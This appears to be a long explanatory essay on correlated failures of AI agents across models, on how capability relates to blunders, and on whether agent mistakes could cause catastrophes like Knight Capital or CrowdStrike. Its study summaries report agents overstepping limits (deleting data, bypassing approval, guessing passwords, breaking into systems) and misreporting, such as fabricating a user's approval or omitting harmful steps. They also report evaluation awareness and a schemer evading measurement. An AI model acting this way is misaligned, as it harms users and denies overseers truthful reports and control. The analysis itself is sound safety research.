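Models from different brands can still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on two other kinds of difference. The first was how far their answers to open-ended prompts differed in meaning. The second was how poorly the answers compressed together as computer files, after adjusting for length and the characters used. This second measure captures differences in how models put text together,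 even when they say much the same thing.

Pairs of models that compressed poorly together shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks when capability and differences in meaning were held fixed, though the association was modest (average correlation −0.22). Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed. When Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose groups of five models that answered by majority vote, the groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. Choosing models this way is useful because it removes about a tenth of the wrong answers, but the models' errors are still far from independent. The benchmarks had fixed answers, and Tieman and Markou leave the study of agents to future work.

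### Programs written separately

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities, who did not talk to one another, each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption.

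Eckhardt and Lee had a mathematical explanation that doesn't require any contact between the programmers. Some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, and independence predicts that two programs both fail on 0.01%. In fact they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of the total, which is 50 times as many. In general,

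P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b)

where a and b are the two programs' chances of failing on a given input. The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this formula to an AI that writes code and another that checks it. Verification standards require the checking organization to be separate from the developer in its technical work, management and funding. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, in which case the checker tends to overlook the writer's mistakes. Ghanem recommends comparing how often the checker misses flaws the writer introduced with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Ghanem acknowledges that it is still a hypothesis that AI systems writing, defending and attacking software all fail together.

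In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and they ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the expected number was about 3 and the actual number was 419. Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this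 mistake in all three languages, often producing programs that failed on the same inputs.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

In this experiment, using different agents, models and languages did not make the failures independent, but voting among three programs still removed two-thirds of them on average. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 failed about 173 times each on average, so the gain from voting is much smaller for them. When two of the three programs contained the geometry mistake, they outvoted the correct one, and the group failed on the same 419 inputs as before.

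These agents took actions, but the experiment counted errors in the programs they wrote, not harmful steps they took while writing them. It also compared those programs against a trusted reference program. An agent deciding whether a folder is safe to delete usually has no comparable reference.

### Do agents at work make the same mistakes?

Agents' actions are harder to compare than quiz answers, because two agents on the same task soon face different situations. Researchers have mostly compared the kinds of mistakes agents make.

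Different agents fail in the same general ways. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found four patterns across model families in 900 runs: agents acted before checking, such as by guessing how a database was organized; replaced something missing with a plausible alternative; were misled by irrelevant data; and lost control of complicated work, for example by sending malformed commands. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the second pattern when it wiped the wrong virtual machines. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 6,028 runs by three leading models. All three failed mostly through wrong facts, faulty algorithms, and changes that broke hidden tests.

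*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software and sorted them into 565 groups by cause. Only 27 groups contained failures from more than one combination. Closely related combinations shared causes more often. Of the nine pairs that differed only in model version or only in software, four shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs.

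This is weak evidence that agents make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues generated new tests for each agent, so the agents mostly did different tasks and had little chance to make the same mistake. The result also depends on how narrowly one defines a mistake. When they grouped failures slightly more loosely, the number of groups shared between agents rose from 13 to 27.

None of these studies measures how often agents make the same mistake in the same situation at about the same time, as a common-cause failure requires. The reports of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting home directories on different people's machines come closer, but they don't show how many other copies handled $HOME correctly.

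Tieman and Markou cite another 2026 case in which hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without any operator's approval. Few of the agents refused. This suggests copies can share a failure to object, but the agents were also coordinating, so they may have influenced one another.

### When one event reaches many agents

An update or outage can affect many agents within minutes, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. It can affect agents that use different models, though they may respond to it differently.

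*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares how 16 models performed in ordinary test environments and in matched ones with an added hazard. When the hazard was a fault in the environment, the agents mishandled it in 49.7% of runs. The rate in the ordinary environments was 0% because they contained no such fault. The increases in false claims of success (from 27.4% of runs to 39.8%) and collateral damage (from 1.5% to 3.5%) are more informative.

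A common-cause failure can happen without a shared flaw in the models, and without every agent failing. Suppose a tool that all 1,000 companies use breaks on one day in 500, and each agent then has an independent 50% chance of destroying data. The average is again one loss a day, but the losses come about 500 at a time, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is about 0.5. Using different models helps only if some of them handle the fault better.

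Releasing a new model can have a similar effect, because many users' agents change their behavior in the same way in the same week. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many agents failed together in a real update or outage. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) studies 385 recorded faults from 40 agent software projects and recommends planning for outages and changed response formats, but it doesn't measure joint failures.

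### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Agents on a team can also spread errors through their messages. For example, one agent might misread a file and report the result, and the others might treat the report as fact. Using different models offers less protection here, because even a capable agent may act on false information from another agent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another, which acted on it. The median path from the original error to the visible symptom had five recorded steps. In 90% of the 29 runs with a system called Magentic-One, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error but didn't use it. Because all 95 runs failed, they don't show how often teams of agents catch such errors.

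In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent did, including in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent made it first. In two frameworks where a manager directs several workers, an error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of agents because it had to get past the manager first.

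Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious disease. In each round, an agent adopts the error from a colleague who holds it with probability β, and drops the error with probability δ. A small error tends to grow if

βλ > δ

where λ measures how closely the agents are connected. It is 4 in a group of five agents who all read one another's messages. For groups like this, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so an error would grow even between two agents, for whom λ is 1. The rule doesn't cover every kind of team. In a strictly one-way chain λ is 0, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

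The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes spread. Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents learn to trust. Agents might be less likely to trust a guess by a fellow agent. The experiment also measured how many agents relied on the notice in their output, not how many took harmful actions.

A broader comparison suggests that teams fail only a little more often than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share for single agents. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked without communicating, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures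 caused, based on the text the agents produced.

The agents in the teams behind the larger figure exchanged no messages, so that figure doesn't really measure errors passed between agents either. The software joined their outputs together without checking them. Results also varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents.

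## Do more capable models blunder less?

A model's error rate, the share of its error that is random, and the damage each error does can rise or fall separately. A newer agent might pick the wrong database half as often as an older one, and a different wrong one each time, but have a password that lets it delete all of them.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein's survey of opinions about intelligence and coherence led to an experimental follow-up. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

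error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers then calculated the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. A high value doesn't mean a lot of error, as two made-up models show:

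| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Stronger model | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The stronger model has a tenth of the weaker model's total error. Its random error is slightly smaller, but its error incoherence, the share of total error that is random, is nine times as high because its bias has almost disappeared.

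The outcome of a potential blunder is often yes or no. Suppose an agent should leave a folder alone but deletes it in a share p of its attempts. With squared error, bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p), and the total is p, so error incoherence (variance divided by total error) is 1 − p. An agent that deletes the folder once in 100 attempts scores 0.99, and one that always deletes it scores 0. A rare failure at a given task therefore counts as almost entirely random, whatever caused it.

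Over many tasks, error incoherence shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Two agents could each fail in 1% of attempts across 1,000 tasks. If one always fails on the same 10 tasks and never on the others, its error incoherence is 0. If the other fails 1% of the time on every task, its error incoherence is 0.99. Retrying after a failure would often help the second agent's users but never the first's.

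### Longer runs, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models available in mid-2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For each attempted software repair, they recorded which of the project's tests passed.

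Their clearest result is that errors were more incoherent on longer tasks, with length measured by how much a model typically reasoned or how many actions an agent typically took. This held for every model and kind of task. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so for those they measured only how much the meaning of the replies varied, which also rose with length. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply to one question about disconnection nearly every time.

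Tasks that take longer also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task, split into a longer half and a shorter half. Success rates were similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent, which means difficulty can't fully explain the incoherence.

Length may still be a symptom of incoherence rather than a cause. When the researchers used the developers' settings to make models reason longer, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that runs long without being made to has usually lost track of the task. This would fit the Cornell study of agents that encounter faults, in which Jha and colleagues found that runs with a meltdown were longer than runs where the agent met a fault and behaved safely.

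### Size has a mixed effect

The Qwen3 models share a design and come in several sizes, so comparing them tests the effect of scale more cleanly than comparing models from different companies. Larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this latter trend noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

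The researchers also asked whether a model learns the right target faster than it learns to move steadily toward it. They wrote a simple optimizer that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The optimizer takes steps of fixed length down the steepest slope. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict its next step from its current position. Then they let each transformer travel on its own, feeding each predicted position back in as the starting point for the next.

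As transformers got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Error incoherence also rose with the number of steps, although it levelled off for the smallest transformers because they got stuck.

Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that failures of advanced AI may look like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that random errors accumulate over a run unless something corrects them, and that actions in the world are often irreversible. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance by a factor of about E and left the bias unchanged, but an agent can't average over irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

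They still think goals matter, because part of a model's bias can come from a training objective that differs from what its developers intended, and a more capable model will only get better at meeting that objective. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals, relative to work on restraining a perfect optimizer.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", which here means the share of a model's error due to variance. In debates about alignment, a coherent agent is usually one whose actions fit together over time and serve a stable set of aims. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would score as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it would hardly ever err and could still pursue goals that people oppose. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score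 as perfectly coherent.

The authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and changed it to "error incoherence." They explained that the term doesn't describe how often a model errs or how consistent its successful runs are. One of them still thought the critic's imagined model would be good news, because if its errors varied that much, any unwanted goal would be unlikely to persist across copies or over time unless training had rewarded it directly.

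That reply has a gap, because the measure compares separate attempts, and the paper lists consistency within a single run as something it did not study. Suppose ten copies of an agent each mistake a different outside company for the target of a security exercise and attack it all night. Their errors vary widely, so error incoherence is high. But each copy pursues its wrong target skilfully and consistently, and each company suffers as much as it would from a deliberate attack.

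A second dispute is over extrapolation. Critics argued that small models and a toy optimizer provide almost no evidence about superintelligence. The small transformers missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the steps, not because they were aiming somewhere else, so a fall in their bias shows growing skill but is little evidence about their goals. The authors answered that error trends have often extended reliably from toy systems to very large models, and that they trust such measurements more than thought experiments.

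Such trends are a good guide to larger models when they point the same way over a wide range of sizes. Here the direction depends on how hard the questions are, so no single trend can be extrapolated. Critics also accused the paper of selective emphasis, noting that in another model family, Gemma 3, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. One author replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings, but those two are the opinion survey and the toy optimizer, and the evidence from actual language models is mixed. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in the revised summary of their work. They now describe the results as "a piece of evidence" for the industrial-accident picture.

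The critics' third objection was that AI companies are working hard to build agents that stay on course through long tasks, so it would be strange if those agents became less coherent. The authors replied that companies reduce total error but don't particularly try to change how it divides into bias and variance. Both sides can be right, because an agent may finish far more week-long projects than its predecessor while its remaining failures vary more from one attempt to the next. But the reply means that high error incoherence is no reason to expect an agent to be bad at carrying out long plans.

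There is a better argument for the paper's relevance than the ones its critics attacked. Many people expect an advanced AI's skills to carry over to new situations better than its goals do. In a well-known example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, and it kept doing so competently after its designers moved the coin. An AI like that should make consistent errors. Mostly scattered errors in capable models are therefore some evidence against this expectation, though weak evidence when the tasks are quizzes and code repairs.

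### A consistent error can still be a mistake

Hägele and colleagues link bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This interpretation fits blunders poorly, because an agent with the right goal can still be consistently mistaken about a fact.

| | Much the same on every attempt (bias) | Varies between attempts (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Every copy sees "test" in a database's name, takes it for a disposable copy and deletes it | One attempt in 50 gets a folder's path wrong and deletes the wrong files |
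| Unwanted goal | Every copy creates a hidden administrator account when it gets the chance | An agent creates such an account in one run out of 1,000, chosen at random to avoid notice |

The geometry error that coding agents from several companies shared belongs in the top left, and nobody would say the agents wanted to make it. Blunders of this kind cause the mass failures described in the previous section and would remain even if developers eliminated random error.

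The bottom right matters for anyone who hopes to rule out scheming with this measure. One of the authors argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. But an agent that acts on its hidden goal once in 1,000 runs has an error incoherence of 0.999 by the yes-or-no formula, the same as an agent that slips once in 1,000 runs. A schemer that behaves perfectly whenever researchers are measuring it would contribute no error.

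So error incoherence helps predict whether a second attempt or a second copy of the agent will repeat a failure. To learn whether the failure was a mistake, researchers need evidence about the agent's beliefs and goals, such as the replays Anthropic and AISI ran with added information.

### Stronger models and ordinary faults

Jha and colleagues tested whether capability changes what agents do after a fault. They compared four generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (nano, mini and full). Each model had 84 runs with a fault in the agent system Codex and another 84 in a second system, Magentic-One.

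Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behavior became more frequent with every step up in both generation and size:

- searching through local files and permissions
- searching the web for hidden or alternative copies of a file
- reading local files unrelated to the task
- getting around a website's limits on access
- switching off checks that protect an internet connection

If a model's place in the order had nothing to do with its behavior, each of the 13 kinds of unsafe behavior would have a 1 in 72 chance of showing this pattern, and on average about 0.2 of them would. Five did, which is far more than chance would produce, even allowing for an agent that searches widely being likely to do several of these things. Larger and more capable models also more often did two or more unsafe things in the same run.

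The other eight kinds, including false claims and contacting outsiders, showed no such steady rise. The five that rose are those that most require skill and inventiveness. A weak model that can't work out how to get around a rate limit will fail harmlessly. The faults also made many tasks impossible as the user had posed them, so better models had little chance to avoid trouble by succeeding. In ordinary work they would succeed more often and meet fewer dead ends.

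Jha and colleagues call their evidence for this "inverse scaling law" limited because they could afford few runs outside GPT-5. OpenAI also trained newer models differently from older ones, so the comparison across generations doesn't isolate the effect of capability. The comparison across sizes of GPT-5.4 isolates it better, but covers only one model family.

Their pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, had mixed results. The model left 32% of its medium- and high-severity behaviors out of its final reports, compared with about half for the models in the main study, and it was much less likely to misreport what it had found. But 53 of its 80 runs included a medium- or high-severity behavior, and the researchers describe its meltdowns as more capable and creative. The pilot used only four of the seven faults, so the overall rates aren't directly comparable.

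### Tests for destructive actions

Developers have begun to test for destructive actions directly. Anthropic built two such tests for Claude Mythos Preview and described them in an April 2026 system card. In one, the agent takes over a half-finished task on a live system, with another model simulating the system's responses. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short and no human is available to help. The agent fails if it does something destructive or gives up without properly looking for a safe solution.

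Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%, for a combined failure rate of 0.8%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, reports combined rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed about one-thirtieth as often as Opus 4.5. The test rightly counts giving up too easily as a failure, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by doing nothing.

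For the other test, Anthropic collected real sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had acted destructively inside the company, for example by deleting files or stopping other people's jobs without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

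Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of these retries, even though every session had originally ended in a destructive act. Many of the original acts were therefore partly due to chance, which is consistent with the hot mess theory. The average could still hide situations where the model acts destructively nearly every time.

Later models didn't keep improving on every measure. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and found that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware it was crossing a line. Those cases look more like overreach than blunders, so better knowledge of the situation wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

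Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that an automated monitor checked real use inside the company. It found the model getting around restrictions to achieve a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions (the individual responses in a session). In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted an approval the user had never written.

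Behavior closer to blundering was rarer, occurring in less than 0.001% of completions. The model once tried to delete a standard Linux system file at the start of an unrelated command. In another case, it was counting alerts that no human had answered and reset the count because it hallucinated a message of praise from a user.

These percentages look tiny partly because they are measured per completion, and a task can involve many completions. If an agent misbehaved in exactly 0.01% of completions, independently each time, a task with 1,000 completions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one case. Anthropic gives only upper limits, so the true rates could be lower, but they could also be higher if the monitor missed cases.

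In Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs it had not received or falsely claim to have finished a task, all of which commonly contribute to blunders. But it was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a need for human approval, and it accepted unverifiable claims of permission more readily. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits contain few very long tasks or tasks with several agents, where compounding and shared errors matter most.

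OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor, but that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol.

Training can reward the wrong habits. Some exercises Anthropic used to teach Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer began at a login screen but supplied no password, and the model earned rewards by guessing one. Anthropic then built new tests with a login screen and found that all of its production models tried to guess the password every time. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the test system in more serious ways.

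Anthropic later judged that around half of its computer-use exercises rewarded such tricks or made them possible, and it withdrew those exercises from future training. It had checked many of them with older models that weren't capable enough to find the tricks. Exercises that are safe for a weak model can therefore teach a more capable one to break things.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that an analysis of the model's internal activity found this awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticizes Anthropic for offering little estimate of how this changes the results. Evaluation awareness could make a model look more careful than it is. It could also make a model look less careful, since in Anthropic's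 cybersecurity incidents the models entered real systems partly because they believed the targets were simulated.

### Fewer errors per step, but more steps

Suppose an old agent causes harm once in 10,000 steps and a new one once in 100,000. On the same work, the new agent would cause harm a tenth as often. But if people gave the old agent tasks of 100 steps and the new one tasks of 2,000, then over a million tasks each, the old agent would cause harm about 10,000 times and the new one about 20,000 times.

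Whether harm from blunders rises or falls depends on whether use or reliability grows faster. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that agents can finish grows about tenfold in a year. If people gave agents tasks that much longer and the number of steps grew in proportion, harm per step would have to fall tenfold each year to keep harm per task constant. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview would be more than enough if it carried over to real work and continued. The records of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 suggest that developers can't count on such gains with every release.

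Long tasks that only replace short ones add no steps, so the extra danger comes from work that nobody would have attempted before, and such work is growing. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) advertises software migrations that Anthropic's engineers could not otherwise have completed. A migration moves a company's code or data from one system to another, so a wrong assumption can do a lot of damage.

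Access can matter more than the error rate or the number of steps. After discovering that Claude had broken into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It confirmed the four known incidents and found no others as severe. Incidents this severe occurred in only about one in 120 million transcripts, but Claude had enough access in those cases to break into real systems.

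But most of those runs probably had no route to an outside system, so they are weak evidence of what the model would have done with one. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Even that figure includes runs that only might have had access. The same model can therefore look thousands of times safer or more dangerous depending on what its environment lets it do.

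Good behavior also encourages people to grant models more access. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, highlights Anthropic's view that the model was its best aligned so far yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic reasoned that a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. In a passage that Jha and colleagues quote, Anthropic includes "dangerous misunderstandings of user requests" among the causes.

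## Could mistakes alone cause a catastrophe?

In most known accidents with AI agents, somebody lost files, money or a few hours of service. No agent's mistake has yet caused a catastrophe, so the debate over whether one could relies on general principles and on accidents with other technology.

### The case that blunders stay small

A blundering agent deletes whatever is in the folder it misjudged, which usually isn't very important, whereas an agent trying to ruin a company would look for its most important data and then the backups. Because the blundering agent isn't trying to cause damage, it also has no reason to resist correction. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped wiping the wrong virtual machines when the user objected.

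A serious loss usually requires several safeguards to fail at once. If a permission limit, a confirmation prompt and a backup each fail independently once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. People also add safeguards after accidents, as Railway did when it began delaying deletions and Amazon did when it began requiring a second person to review changes to live systems.

These points hold for most mistakes, but not all. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because both were on the same volume, so the backups were not an independent safeguard. Agents also often leave harmful steps out of their final reports, so a user may not know there is anything to correct.

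A more ambitious argument is that, to harm humanity permanently, an AI would have to defeat billions of people, in many places, who would keep trying to repair the damage for years. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up, whereas an AI that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it.

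The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar view of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says that to cause this, systems would need a range of advanced abilities, including evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and blocking countermeasures. An agent is very unlikely to do all of that by accident.

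This is a strong argument about permanent loss of control, but it applies much less to deaths. Unintended contamination can kill many people, and later recovery can't undo those deaths. Neither Carlsmith's contrast nor the report's list of abilities implies that mistakes can't cause such a disaster. The argument also assumes that people have time to respond before most of the damage is done.

### Normal accidents

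Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI may look like industrial accidents. The best-known theory of how those become large comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) was partly a response to the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties:

- **Interactive complexity:** the parts affect one another in ways that operators can't fully observe or predict.
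- **Tight coupling:** there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one immediately affects the next.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the accident at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, causing two pumps that cooled the reactor to shut off. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Then a second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

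All of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators, who had about 2,000 alarms in their control room, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI systems have both of Perrow's properties, perhaps to a greater degree than nuclear plants. These AI systems are opaque and can act too fast for a supervisor to step in. Automatic safeguards add parts that can fail, and they can lead operators to trust the system too much. Maas also warned that people may get few warning shots, because it is hard to say what a near miss looks like in an opaque system.

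Maas wrote before today's agents existed, and the description only partly fits them. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds is tightly coupled to it. But agents leave logs of their commands, so near misses should be easier to find than Maas feared, if someone reads the logs.

Maas also identified settings where the risk is more manageable because they have protections that a battlefield lacks. When an algorithm advises a court, for example, people carry out its advice slowly enough to notice errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which encourages them to share lessons.

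*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* points out that decentralizing a system reduces coupling but adds complexity, while centralizing it does the reverse. A company that replaces one agent with ten from different developers may have fewer failures that spread instantly but more interactions that nobody understands.

Other researchers doubt that serious accidents are inevitable. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a rival tradition that studies high-reliability organizations, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, which run complex, interdependent systems with excellent safety records. Researchers credit these records to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most and learning from failures. Few companies that run coding agents are organized this way, but Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues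 that people and AI together must work like a high-reliability organization wherever errors could be catastrophic.

Perrow did not think every disaster was a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious failures of management, although Scharre lists Challenger as a normal accident. It is encouraging that better management could have prevented these disasters, but they also show that a system that is safe in principle can still kill thousands of people because of how an organization runs it.

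Organizations can also come to see an unsafe practice as normal when people break a safety rule repeatedly and nothing terrible happens. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes this central idea from a study of the Challenger disaster and argues that the same thing is now happening in AI development. Running an agent with full access and no sandbox could become normal in this way, since it causes no trouble on most days.

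Normal accident theory identifies systems to worry about, but it doesn't predict how often they will have accidents. "Inevitable" means only that an accident will happen given enough time, and Scharre concedes that designers often can't predict how long. Two well-documented software accidents, neither involving an AI agent, show more concretely how large a mistake can get.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

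Knight Capital, a trading firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its accident began with a function called Power Peg, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 the firm moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled. Knight did not retest it after the change.

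In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, an old trading function, but a technician missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending out trades long after it had filled them.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update with 21 input fields to software that expected 20, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). A program that should have caught the error had its own bug, and Windows machines that received the update crashed.

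| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Time until people stopped the fault | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Extent | 4 million trades in 154 stocks | About 8.5 million Windows devices |
| Cost | More than $460 million | An estimated $5–10 billion for Fortune 500 companies |
| Recovery | Investors rescued the firm | About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors online after ten days |

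The device count comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports the cost estimate second-hand. It also reports a study that found service disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, with some disruptions affecting patient care.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the losses. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

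The trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The SEC warned that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight's accident had limited effects because the firm eventually stopped the trading and because the harm was financial. Other traders gained some of the money Knight lost. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a competitor.

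Only some machines could receive CrowdStrike's update, which limited the accident. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update reached only Windows machines that ran a recent version of the software and were online during those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it, but it didn't revive those that had already crashed. People repaired these by hand at first, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later.

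By July 24, the number of Windows sensors online (the company's software on each machine) was more than 97% of the usual level, and by July 29 it was about 99%. These figures include machines that never crashed, so they probably make the recovery look faster than it was for the machines that crashed.

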